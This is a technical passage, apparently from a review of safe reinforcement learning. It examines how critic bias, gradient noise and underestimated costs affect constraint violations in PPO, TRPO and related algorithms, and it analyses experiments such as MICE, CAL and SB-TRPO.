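Suppose training uses the limit d − m instead of d, and a theorem bounds the violation of this stricter limit by F. The true cost is then at most d − m + F, so setting the margin m equal to F keeps it within d. Mondal and Aggarwal describe this as a "conservative constraint" trick that could extend their result to zero violation.

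In the second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the margin shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. The sum of the margins therefore grows about as fast as the sum of the estimation errors, and cancels all but a bounded part of it. In early episodes, the margin exceeds the slack, so no policy can meet the stricter limit and violations can occur.

The stricter limit also lowers the return, but we can bound the loss by mixing policies. If the original limit is 25 and the margin is 4, the stricter limit is 21. Following a safe policy with a cost of 5 in 20% of episodes, and the best policy under the original limit in the rest, gives an average cost of at most 21. The best policy under the stricter limit therefore loses at most 20% of the difference in return between those two policies.

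With a biased critic, F cannot fall below a fixed floor, so the margin has to be permanent. In the theorem of Jain and colleagues, with the same γ of 0.99 and slack of 10, a critic error of at most 0.02 requires a margin of about 4.2. If the error may exceed about 0.05, the required margin is larger than the slack and the method fails. Even when it works, it limits only the average violation over a long run.

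Choosing the margin requires an upper limit on the floor, and therefore on the critic's largest error over all states and actions. That error is as hard to know here as in the per-update bounds. Mondal and Aggarwal suggest that theory can sometimes supply such a limit for ε_bias. In their example, a two-layer network of width w has an approximation error of order w^(−1/8). The floor scales with the sixth root of this error, or w^(−1/48), so halving it would take a network about 280 trillion times as wide.

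Tabular algorithms can calculate their margins from visit counts because their estimates are averages, whose errors shrink at a known rate. No such formula exists for the bias of a typical neural critic, so in practice, setting a margin requires measuring that bias.

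## Measurements of value and gradient error in deep policy optimization

In a simulator, researchers can pause a training run, freeze the policy and critic, and collect far more data than the algorithm uses. They can then compare the algorithm's estimates with nearly exact values, and sometimes check whether an update raised the return.

### Gradient estimates from small batches

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018, presented at a conference in 2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured value and gradient error in TRPO and PPO. They trained three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the Humanoid. Each update used 2,048 recorded steps, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

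At several points in training, they froze the policy, estimated its gradient from separate batches and compared the estimates with a reference gradient. The reference used ten million steps in the main Humanoid test and about one million in the appendix, which covers all three robots. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Estimates from about 2,000 steps agreed poorly with the reference. Agreement was worst on the Humanoid and fell as training went on, and some cosines were zero or negative. The agents still kept improving.

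This test measures only variance. The formula for the reference gradient uses the same kind of advantage estimates as the small-batch gradients, from GAE and the learned critic, and the paper describes no reference computed without a critic. Any bias from the critic affects both gradients, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

### Separating bias from noise

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a reference gradient that does not depend on a critic. For each frozen policy, they ran about two million episodes and judged actions only by the total rewards that followed. The tasks were Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a two-dimensional robot run. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 steps.

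They describe each gradient estimator by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. With a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine is about

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Larger batches reduce ν/B, but they cannot raise the expected cosine above c, so an alignment below 1 reflects a bias in direction.

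On HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues compared PPO's estimator with that of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares episodes that begin in the same state. From update 500 to update 5,000, PPO's estimator always had lower alignment than GRPO's. Its alignment fell more during training when it relied heavily on the critic's predictions. In 200-step episodes, the heaviest reliance they tested corresponds to λ = 0.95, the value that Ilyas and colleagues used, so the critic biases the gradient's direction at an ordinary setting.

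The critic also reduced noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. Suppose PPO's estimator has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO's has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. With 1,000 episodes per batch, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 16,000 episodes, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.89 for GRPO.

Training runs followed this pattern. PPO usually led with small batches, and GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons with the largest batches. But on HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, PPO set to rely less on the critic still led at 65,536 episodes per batch. In that case, the critic's bias seems to have done less harm than the noise the critic removed would have done.

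The same measurements suggest that noise could explain why the cosines in the earlier study were so low. In 200-step episodes of HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale was about 4,000. A batch of 2,048 steps would contain about ten such episodes, so the expected cosine would be about 0.05 even without bias. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of the episode. They also made only one update per batch, whereas PPO normally makes many, and measured only one training run for each version of PPO.

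### Errors in the critic's predictions

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the critic directly. On Walker2d, its predictions closely matched its training targets, even on held-out data, but they differed from the true values on that data by about 50%. The critic could match its targets without being accurate because the targets were the previous critic's predictions plus the estimated advantages. Its error relative to the returns was small on the training data, so the problem was mainly with new data.

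The error in the advantages could differ from 50%. The critic's error changes how actions compare only if it varies between the states they lead to, and an average relative error does not measure this variation. Some of the 50% may also be chance variation in the returns that the test compared with predictions.

Measuring the advantage error itself is harder. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) compares GAE estimates with advantages from 1,000-step runs in MuJoCo, but describes the results as rough diagnostics. Exact errors are available only in simple cases, such as problems with a finite number of states. Critics for language models have similar problems, and *Privy to the Foil* (2026) found that a PPO critic's error generally grew over the course of an answer.

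A critic with large errors can still be useful. Ilyas and colleagues compared the learned critic with a nearly exact value function, fitted to five million steps from the current policy, and found that the nearly exact one reduced the variance of the gradient estimate much more. When they estimated the gradient from 2,000 steps, the learned critic reduced variance only slightly more than using no critic. Yet agents trained without a critic earned little more than a tenth of the reward of agents trained with one.

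### The surrogate and the true return

Ilyas and colleagues tested the improvement theorems more directly by checking whether policies with a higher surrogate also had a higher return. They moved a frozen policy's parameters along the direction of its next update and along a random direction. At each point, they computed the surrogate and estimated the true return from a million steps.

Early in training, the surrogate and the return rose and fell together. Later, directions that raised a surrogate computed from an ordinary batch of about 2,000 steps often lowered the return. An algorithm could not easily detect this from its own data, because the return looked jagged when estimated from so few steps.

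They then repeated the test with several orders of magnitude more data for the surrogate. For TRPO, the surrogate matched the true return much more closely. Later in training, the PPO update direction still led to a lower return.

TRPO's surrogate also uses a learned critic, so this result suggests that noise rather than the critic's bias caused most of its earlier mismatch. PPO's problem persisted with abundant data, so noise cannot be the main cause. Biased advantages could explain it, but so could steps beyond the region where the surrogate is accurate. Both algorithms used GAE with the same γ and λ, so PPO's update rule is the more likely cause. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because the two algorithms had separately trained critics and only PPO normalized its rewards.

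These tests show the landscape only at selected points in training, so they establish that some updates point in a harmful direction but not what share do. TRPO's steps were also larger than usual, with KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13 instead of 0.01. For the Humanoid, the limit of 0.07 raises the loss permitted by Achiam and colleagues' Proposition 1 from about 1,400ε′ to about 3,700ε′. The proposition is therefore vacuous for most policies in this experiment, even with exact advantages.

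### How far PPO moves the policy

PPO usually clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities at 0.8 and 1.2. If an action has a positive estimated advantage, PPO stops raising its probability once the ratio exceeds 1.2. If the estimated advantage is negative, PPO stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further out of range but does not pull it back. All actions share the network's parameters, so an update that responds to other actions can still push the ratio further out. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that this can happen and reports ratios far above 1.2 on almost all the tasks it tested. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) cites earlier measurements of up to 40. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) describes growing evidence that PPO may depart from its intended trust region.

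These maximum ratios can exaggerate how much a policy has changed. The total variation between two policies is half the average of |ratio − 1| over actions sampled from the old policy. If an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.04, the ratio is 40 but the total variation may be only 0.039. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that keeping all ratios between 0.5 and 2 would effectively enforce a trust region in total variation.

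The KL divergence between the old and new policies can be large even when the probability ratio for the recorded action is acceptable. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first action. If the new policy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ratio for the first action is 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite because the new policy never chooses the third action.

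According to *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured an average KL divergence of about 0.05 for both TRPO and PPO in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. For γ = 0.99, the penalized TRPO update allows at most 0.000013 in any state, so this average is almost 4,000 times too large for that guarantee. Engstrom and colleagues also found that implementation details outside the core algorithm account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, so the clipping rule is probably not the main reason for PPO's better scores.

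### Training the critic more

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, tested whether PPO performs well because it limits policy change. On Hopper, standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, consistently exceeded its ratio limit. Single-pass PPO and plain policy gradient, which has no clipping and makes one policy update per batch, both stayed within the limit but scored lower than standard PPO. Staying inside a trust region was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

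They propose that PPO outperforms plain policy gradient because it trains its critic more. In their setup, PPO makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps in minibatches of 64, which gives the critic 320 gradient steps per batch. Plain policy gradient normally gives its critic one. When they raised that one to 50 or more and still updated the policy once per batch, plain policy gradient matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker and outperformed it on Ant and Humanoid.

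The table gives their average rewards on three of these tasks and the variation across training runs. The runs lasted 5 million steps for Hopper and Walker and 10 million for HalfCheetah.

| Task | Policy gradient, λ = 0.95 | PPO, λ = 0.95 | Policy gradient, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,602 ± 232 | 1,965 ± 478 | 2,323 ± 436 | 1,611 ± 541 |
| Walker | 3,458 ± 647 | 2,528 ± 507 | 3,124 ± 988 | 1,432 ± 612 |
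| HalfCheetah | 4,929 ± 807 | 4,489 ± 2,700 | 4,381 ± 222 | 2,604 ± 1,238 |

Setting λ to 1 removes the critic's bias from the gradient, except for the effect of cut-off episodes, but all six averages fell. The added noise apparently did more damage than the bias had. With the better-trained critic, policy gradient lost only about a tenth of its reward, while PPO lost more than 40% on Walker and HalfCheetah.

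The comparison between the algorithms is less clear than these scores suggest. In every task except Hopper, policy gradient used a learning rate of 0.0007 and PPO used 0.0003. PPO's default settings were also poor for the two hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid, where it did much better with two passes over groups of 512 steps. The experiment shows that plain policy gradient with a well-trained critic can compete with PPO, but not that it would beat a carefully tuned PPO.

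Wang and colleagues also measured the critic's error as the difference between an episode's return and the critic's prediction for its first state. With more critic steps, the difference shrank and eventually fluctuated around zero, while the reward rose. But the critic's predictions may be accurate for the first state and wrong for the states that different actions lead to, so this measure is closer to a level error than to an advantage error. The test episodes also used the policy without its usual randomness, whereas the critic had learned the values of the stochastic policy.

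### Values that change faster than the critic

Their explanation is that true values change faster than the critic can follow. In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially, so a small change in the policy may greatly change the return. If the growth rate κ exceeds −ln γ, they bound the change in return by a multiple of x^α, where x is the size of the change in the policy's parameters and α = −ln γ / κ. The critic's predictions, by contrast, change at most in proportion to the change in its own parameters.

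They conclude that the number of critic steps needed per policy step is at least proportional to β₁^α/β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates of the policy and critic. If γ is 0.99 and small differences double about every 35 time steps, α is about 0.5. Cutting the policy's learning rate to a hundredth would then reduce the required number of critic steps only to a tenth.

This argument shows only how quickly values could change. It also relies on a bound that assumes a deterministic policy, and random actions may smooth the return. When Ilyas and colleagues estimated the Humanoid's return from enough data, they found it was fairly smooth near the policy they tested.

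Even without chaos, a critic fitted to an earlier policy's data lags behind the current policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes this lag in its bounds. The lag remains even if the critic network can represent every value function exactly. If it cannot, the bounds also include an error that training does not remove.

Later experiments partly support the emphasis on the critic. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) found that critic accuracy largely determined how stable training was. In all but one configuration, updating the critic until its error fell below a threshold beat every fixed schedule. These tests used bandit problems, in which each episode has only one step, so the critic never learned from its own predictions about later states.

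*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* tests a version of PPO that changes the policy under evaluation only after the critic's estimates settle. This version had a higher average score than PPO on 11 of 16 Atari games, with a statistically significant gain on six and no significant loss. Its policy changes were about twice as large as PPO's, measured by KL divergence. On simulated robots, however, its median score was about the same as PPO's.

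The experiments of Wei and colleagues also limit the claim that critic accuracy matters most. With large enough batches, GRPO, which has no critic, often matched or beat PPO. A good critic is most valuable when each update has little data, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

### Lost guarantees and harmful updates

Agents often improve despite these errors. This is consistent with the theorems, which only give conditions under which the return cannot fall. If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the update may still raise the return.

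Wei and colleagues explain why poor gradient estimates can be good enough. A parameter step of length η changes the return by η times the length of the true gradient times the cosine of the angle between the step and that gradient, with an error of at most βη²/2, where β limits how quickly the gradient changes. Any positive cosine therefore improves the return if the step is small enough. Even a cosine of 0.05 carries information, because their HalfCheetah policy has 5,772 parameters and a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.013, positive or negative. Over many updates, random errors partly cancel while the progress adds up.

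Bias does not cancel in this way, but it is not always harmful. If the bias in the gradient is smaller in norm than the true gradient, the average update still points in a direction that increases the return. The true gradient usually shrinks as the policy approaches a good solution, so a bias that was harmless early in training may later reverse that direction. This could contribute to the late mismatch between surrogate and return, though the experiments do not isolate this effect.

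PPO's design may also limit the damage. The first gradient step in each round is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Later steps reuse the same data, and *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes them as progressively less trustworthy and shows that clipping implicitly controls their combined length.

A rising training curve does not show monotonic improvement. A run of 5 million steps with 2,048 steps per batch has about 2,400 rounds of updates, and the curve could rise overall even if hundreds of those rounds lowered the return. An agent trained in a simulator can recover from them, but one that learns in the real world has to act with each worse policy until it recovers.

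Experiments also show policies getting worse during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO's reward fell after about 2 million steps on Walker and Ant. The cause may be too many policy updates per batch, since PPO with fewer and larger updates did much better on Ant. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies can worsen dramatically after initial progress, and that existing methods reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

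The clearest case of harm from critic error comes from Four Rooms, a small grid world where *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* could compare the critic with the true values. PPO's critic overestimated the value of regions that the agent rarely visited, and the policy got worse there. Later updates led the agent to avoid these regions, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the critic. Performance collapsed around iteration 80. The version that waited for the critic to settle reached the optimal policy.

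This is one small environment, and most of the other studies did not trace a fall in return to a particular error. They also measured only rewards. For a constrained agent, a rising return is not evidence of safety, because the agent may be getting the higher return by exceeding the cost limit.

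## Underestimated costs and constraint violations in training experiments

A cost critic that underestimates future cost could make a dangerous policy look acceptable. To study this, some researchers compare a critic's predictions with the costs that actually follow, while others change the cost estimates and check whether violations change too. Nearly all of these experiments use simulated robots. In the navigation tasks of Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium, a small robot drives to goals, presses buttons or circles an area while avoiding hazards. In the velocity tasks, MuJoCo robots must run without exceeding a speed limit.

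### Comparing cost critics with observed costs

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* measured the error in the critics' cost predictions for CPO and PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method that bases the cost weight on the current excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess and the rate at which the cost is rising. The researchers estimated the true discounted cost from various states by averaging 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In several tasks, the critics of both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training.

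This comparison concerns the predicted cost of states, but the policy update depends on advantages. If the critic underestimates every state's cost by the same amount, the comparison between actions does not change, so underestimation distorts CPO's update only if it is larger after some actions than after others. The paper argues that the harm from underestimation occurs in high-cost regions, but its graphs show a single difference at each point in training and do not separate dangerous states from safe ones.

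### Why the estimates were low

The paper's explanation is that minimizing over noisy cost estimates biases them downward. This fits Q-learning better than CPO, whose critic learns from observed costs without taking a minimum. The paper's own algorithm, which has a CPO version, also takes no minimum. Zero-mean noise alone does not bias a critic that learns from observed costs without taking a minimum.

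The critics' lag behind the policy may account for part of the gap while the expected cost is rising. But when the cost is falling, as it usually does at some point in constrained training, lag makes the predictions too high. If the critics also underestimated costs during those periods, lag cannot fully explain the gap.

Selection could produce a more persistent underestimate. Suppose two routes around an obstacle each have a true expected cost of 5, but a noisy batch leads the critic to predict 4 for states along the left route and 6 for states along the right. An update that lowers the estimated cost sends the robot left more often, so it now mostly visits states whose cost the critic underestimates. New data from the left route will correct this error, but the next update will again favor whichever states the critic underestimates.

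Underestimation may also have more ordinary causes. Networks usually start with predictions near zero, and costs are never negative, so a slow-learning critic underestimates them early in training. Time limits can also cause underestimation if costs after the cutoff are left out and the time step isn't an input to the critic. With a steady cost per step, γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, the critic's predictions would be about 10% too low early in the episode.

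These explanations predict different patterns of error. Error from lag should change sign when the trend in cost reverses, error from a slow start should fade, and error from selection should be largest in states that the last update made more common. The published graphs do not test these predictions, so the evidence that the critics underestimated costs is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

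### Adding a cost near remembered hazards

The paper's remedy is memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), which adds an artificial cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. The program stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, after compressing each one with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. For each new state, it finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes

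extra cost = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ)),

where l is the distance to a stored state, ξ = 0.001, and the sum runs over those 10 states. If all 10 are at distance 0, the extra cost is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is about 0.1. The program then normalizes these values.

A correction factor w multiplies the extra cost. After the critic's nth update, the rule is

w_new = max(γⁿ · (w − α · error / extra cost), 0),

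where α is a step size and the error is the critic's estimate minus the true cost. The program approximates the true cost by the discounted cost along recorded episodes. An underestimate has a negative error, so it pushes w up, and an overestimate pushes w down.

The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost fade, which the convergence proof requires. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.007 after 500 updates. It also multiplies the correction for new errors, so the correction eventually disappears even if the critic still underestimates costs. The convergence theorem covers only finite problems in which a table stores a separate value for each state-action pair.

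MICE also has its own version of CPO's Proposition 2. The new limit on the true cost is

J_C(new) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)²,

where I is the discounted total of the weighted extra cost under the new policy. The extra cost thus works as a safety margin. An average of 0.1 per step lowers the bound by 10 when γ is 0.99, but with the usual KL limit and an ε_C of 0.1, the last term is still about 140. The proof also assumes exact cost advantages, so it leaves out the estimation bias that MICE is meant to correct. And it computes the extra cost over the old policy's states, then treats the result as the new policy's total, which ignores the shift in visited states.

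### What the MICE experiments show

The main experiments in the MICE paper covered four navigation and four velocity tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 10 million training steps and six random seeds per method. They compared two versions of MICE, one built on CPO and one on PID Lagrangian, with CPO, PID Lagrangian, CUP, Saute and Simmer. The last two aim for zero violations by adding the remaining safety budget to the state.

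MICE violated the constraint less than the methods it builds on and earned similar or higher rewards in most comparisons. In the velocity tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Saute and Simmer largely did too, but they earned lower rewards. Methods that earned clearly higher rewards than MICE on a task, such as CPO in one car task and PID Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, exceeded the limit there. The paper presents these results as learning curves without numerical totals, so it is hard to judge how much MICE reduced violations.

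The critic's measured error also moved close to zero, partly because the design adds a positive cost to the training targets, which raises the predictions. The critic learns from real and artificial costs combined, while the reference value counts only real ones. An average error near zero can therefore come from an underestimate and an overestimate that cancel, so it does not establish that the cost advantages are accurate.

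In one of two further tests of why MICE works, the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The policies earned less reward, and they violated constraints more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Adding the same cost in every state cannot change how actions compare, so this result suggests that the benefit depends on where the extra cost applies.

In the other test, PID Lagrangian used two cost critics and took the larger of their predictions. This reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it, and violations were still more frequent than with MICE. Taking the larger prediction raises the estimate regardless of why it was low, so the test does not show whether minimization caused the underestimate.

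MICE raises the cost estimates, adds a margin to the constraint and warns the robot before it reaches a hazard. The margin alone would reduce violations even with an exact critic. The early warning could also help by giving the algorithm a signal at many more time steps, since the navigation tasks otherwise assign a cost only when something has gone wrong. The experiments therefore support MICE as a remedy but do not establish what share of the original violations came from underestimation.

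### Underestimation with replayed data

The minimization argument fits off-policy actor-critic algorithms better. These store past experience and reuse it for many updates. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied one of them, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC). Its critic predicts the cost of individual actions, and the policy moves directly toward those with low predictions. The critic's training targets include its own prediction for the policy's next action, so an underestimate can spread from one state to another. The stored data also come from older policies and may contain few examples of what the current policy does.

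Wu and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with average discounted costs over 100 episodes, on Hopper and on a task in which a robot presses buttons among hazards. The predictions were far too low, and the policies often exceeded the limit.

This method also uses the critic to set the cost weight, so if the critic's estimates are too low overall, the weight can fall while the policy exceeds the limit. Wu and colleagues point out that this makes errors in a cost critic more harmful than errors in a reward critic, which can still be useful if it ranks actions correctly.

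One correction trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights, then estimates the policy's cost as their mean prediction plus k times the standard deviation. If four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 26, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. With a cost limit of 25, the policy passes at k = 0.5, where the estimate is 24.1, but the program treats it as unsafe at k = 2, where the estimate is 27.5.

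This raises the estimate only where the critics disagree. If all four predicted 20 and the true cost were 26, no value of k would raise the estimate. Something like this may have happened in the button task, where even the corrected estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare, which makes their values hard to learn.

The complete algorithm, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), also changes how the cost weight reacts. In place of the weight λ, the policy update uses

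max(0, λ + c · (estimated cost − d)),

where c is a positive constant. With λ = 1 and c = 10, an estimated cost 0.5 above the limit gives an effective weight of 6, and one 0.5 below the limit gives zero. The policy therefore responds at once to a change in estimated cost, without waiting for λ to adjust. This reduced the swings in cost, and the more stable policies collected data from a narrower range of situations. The critics then agreed more closely, and the corrected estimate gradually approached the true cost.

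To test the correction, Wu and colleagues set k to zero and kept the rest of CAL unchanged. Violations increased markedly on Hopper and two button tasks, and the policy did not settle within the limit in either button task. Larger values of k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also limited the reward.

This is a cleaner intervention than MICE because only the margin on the cost estimate changes. The mechanism is also clear, since an error in the level of the estimate changes the cost weight. But raising the estimate would lower the cost even if the critic were exact. A stronger test would check whether the excess over the limit matches the measured underestimate and disappears when the average error reaches zero. The margin also discourages actions whose costs the critics disagree about, so it affects the ranking of actions as well as the level of the estimates.

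On the benchmarks, CAL needed between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the MICE experiments. Wu and colleagues report that CAL reached about the same reward and cost as the best methods that use only fresh data, with fewer violations during training. Reusing data increases the critic's error but reduces how much potentially unsafe experience training requires.

They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform that bids on behalf of advertisers, each with a target return on investment. The four-week test covered 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers, and the program could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the targets at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for CUP, the next best method, and its advertisers' payments were more than twice as high. In each of the first two weeks, one competitor had a slightly lower violation rate.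 The test took place outside a simulator, but it compared complete algorithms, so it provides little evidence about the role of the cost correction.

### Replacing observed returns with critic-based estimates

A test in *SB-TRPO* comes closer to showing the effect of biased advantages. Safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO) is an algorithm for tasks where the goal is zero violations. At each update, it calculates the largest predicted cost reduction available within the trust region and requires the update to achieve at least a fraction β of it. If the largest reduction is 2 and β is 0.75, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 1.5. The algorithm uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

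In practice, the program calculates one step aimed only at raising the reward and another aimed only at lowering the cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. To reach the required reduction of 1.5, the mixture gives the cost step a weight of 83% and the reward step 17%. When both steps are used, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 cuts the weight of the reward step by a fifth.

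Because this design never compares the total cost with a limit, a level error has no effect. If the program underestimated every cost advantage by half, the required reduction would also halve and the mixture would stay the same, whereas the same error led to repeated violations in the fast/slow machine example. Estimation errors can therefore distort SB-TRPO's updates only by changing the direction of the cost step or the reward step.

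SB-TRPO normally has no critic and uses Monte Carlo estimates, which add up the observed rewards or costs and correspond to GAE with λ = 1. The researchers replaced these with critic-based GAE at λ = 0.95, which gives much less weight to observed costs that occur long after an action. If a robot hits a hazard 50 steps after an action, the observed cost has a weight of about 0.61 in the Monte Carlo estimate but only 0.05 in GAE, where the critic's predictions account for the rest.

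The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, with the safe reward in parentheses. The safe reward is the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. Each figure is an average over five seeds.

| Task | Monte Carlo, β = 0.75 | GAE, β = 0.75 | GAE, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 0.66 (1.4) | 0.40 (5.9) | 0.62 (2.3) |
| Point Goal | 0.68 (1.6) | 0.51 (5.0) | 0.69 (1.7) |
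| Car Circle | 0.99 (7.5) | 0.96 (10.2) | 0.99 (8.0) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 (48) | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.98 (18) |

With β at 0.75, GAE made both Goal tasks much less safe. The differences of 0.26 and 0.17 are unlikely to be due to chance, since the reported spread between seeds implies a standard error of about 0.05 for each. Safety hardly changed in the other two tasks. GAE raised reward in three tasks but nearly eliminated it on Swimmer, where results differed widely between seeds.

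Raising β to 0.8 restored most of the lost safety in Car Goal and all of it in Point Goal, but removed most of the extra reward. Without a critic, raising β from 0.70 to 0.75 changed the share of safe episodes in these tasks by only 0.01 to 0.02. A value of β tuned for one estimator may therefore be unsafe with the other.

### Bias, noise and reward in the ablation

The drop in safety could have causes other than bias, because GAE also reduces noise. A trust-region step has a limited length, so when the gradient is noisy, much of the step goes in useless directions and the robot learns its task more slowly. With GAE, the robots in the Goal tasks became far more active. In Car Goal, the average return of a safe episode (the safe reward divided by the share of safe episodes) rose from about 2 to about 15.

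A robot that makes more trips has more chances to hit something. If each unit of reward carried the same independent risk, seven times the reward would lower the share of safe Car Goal episodes from 0.66 to about 0.06. The share was actually 0.40, so the robot trained with GAE seems to have taken less risk for each unit of reward. This estimate is rough because some hazards have little to do with progress toward a goal, but greater activity could explain the whole drop.

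Results for other algorithms also show that safety depends closely on how active the policy is. With a limit of zero, CPO completed 86% of Point Goal episodes safely, even though it used critics and the same λ of 0.95. But its average reward was negative, so it made no useful progress. With a limit of 15, its reward became slightly positive and the share of safe episodes fell to 69%. Training with a critic does not in itself make a policy less safe than Monte Carlo training does.

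It is also unclear from the results whether the GAE runs used a critic for rewards only or critics for both rewards and costs. The published code includes both versions. If the runs used only a reward critic, cost-critic bias cannot have caused the drop.

A run with a critic and λ = 1 would help separate these explanations, because the critic would then reduce noise without biasing the average gradient, except through cut-off episodes. If safety fell as much as it did with λ = 0.95, lower noise and faster learning would be the more likely cause. If safety stayed near the Monte Carlo level while the reward rose, bias would be more plausible. Matching the runs by reward instead of by β would also help, because it would compare equally active robots.

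To check their approximations, the researchers compared predicted changes in the cost surrogate with its actual changes on the same recorded data and found the predictions accurate. Like CPO's check on its own steps, this comparison can reveal errors from the linear approximation but not errors in the advantage estimates.

### Violations without a critic

The Monte Carlo runs also show that violations can remain common when an algorithm avoids critic bias. One SB-TRPO theorem states that, with exact gradients, a sufficiently small update lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. Another states that, for finite problems and exact full updates, the cost converges to its lowest possible value. Yet after 20 million steps without a critic, about a third of episodes in both Goal tasks still contained a violation.

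The cost did not fall steadily during training either. On Swimmer, some updates failed to lower it, which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates. In Car Circle, policies that had nearly stopped violating the constraint sometimes became unsafe again for a while. The researchers explain that the update does not account for how close a safe policy is to an unsafe one. In the Goal tasks, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard receives the same cost of zero as one that stays far away, so most of the data give the algorithm little information about how to make the policy safer.

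## Rare violations and deliberately pessimistic cost estimates

A program learns what is dangerous from the violations in its data, but successful training makes violations rare. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. As a policy gets safer, its safety estimates become less accurate, and the policy may then become unsafe again.

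One response is to collect more violations on purpose. A more common response is to make the cost estimates or the limit deliberately pessimistic, so that the remaining errors mostly make the policy more cautious than necessary.

### Error bounds for safer policies

Yang and colleagues aim for zero violations, so their safety estimate depends only on when the first violation occurs. For a state s, the estimate is F(s) = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until the policy first violates the constraint. With their discount factor of 0.97, a violation 10 steps away gives 0.74, one 100 steps away gives 0.05, and a policy that never violates the constraint gives 0.

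Their Theorem 1 covers a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages γ^N over K separate runs from the same state. If N has a finite mean μ and a finite variance σ², the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ.

Theorem 2 compares two policies using a measure of distance to a violation. A policy is safer in a state if its next step is less likely to reduce that distance. The theorem assumes that the distance changes by at most a fixed amount per step and that, far from any violation, the time needed to cover the first stretch of it is only weakly correlated with the time needed for the rest. Under these assumptions, the safer policy has a larger mean μ and a σ at least as large, so the bound in Theorem 1 grows.

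Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk that moves one step toward a violation with probability p and otherwise one step away. Their variance formula multiplies by the square of the starting distance instead of the distance, but the variance rises with safety under either formula. The table compares the actual error with the bound for a walk that starts 10 steps from a violation, with 100 runs and γ = 0.97.

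| p | Average steps to violation | Typical relative error | Bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 2% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 6% | 520% |

The error rises as the walk gets safer, but the bound rises far faster. The bound's second term does not contain K, so in the last row that term stays at about 510% even with unlimited runs, although the estimate converges to the true value. The term arises because the proof compares both the estimate and the true value with γ^μ. Once σ exceeds about 33 steps, this term alone is larger than any possible relative error, so the bound is vacuous.

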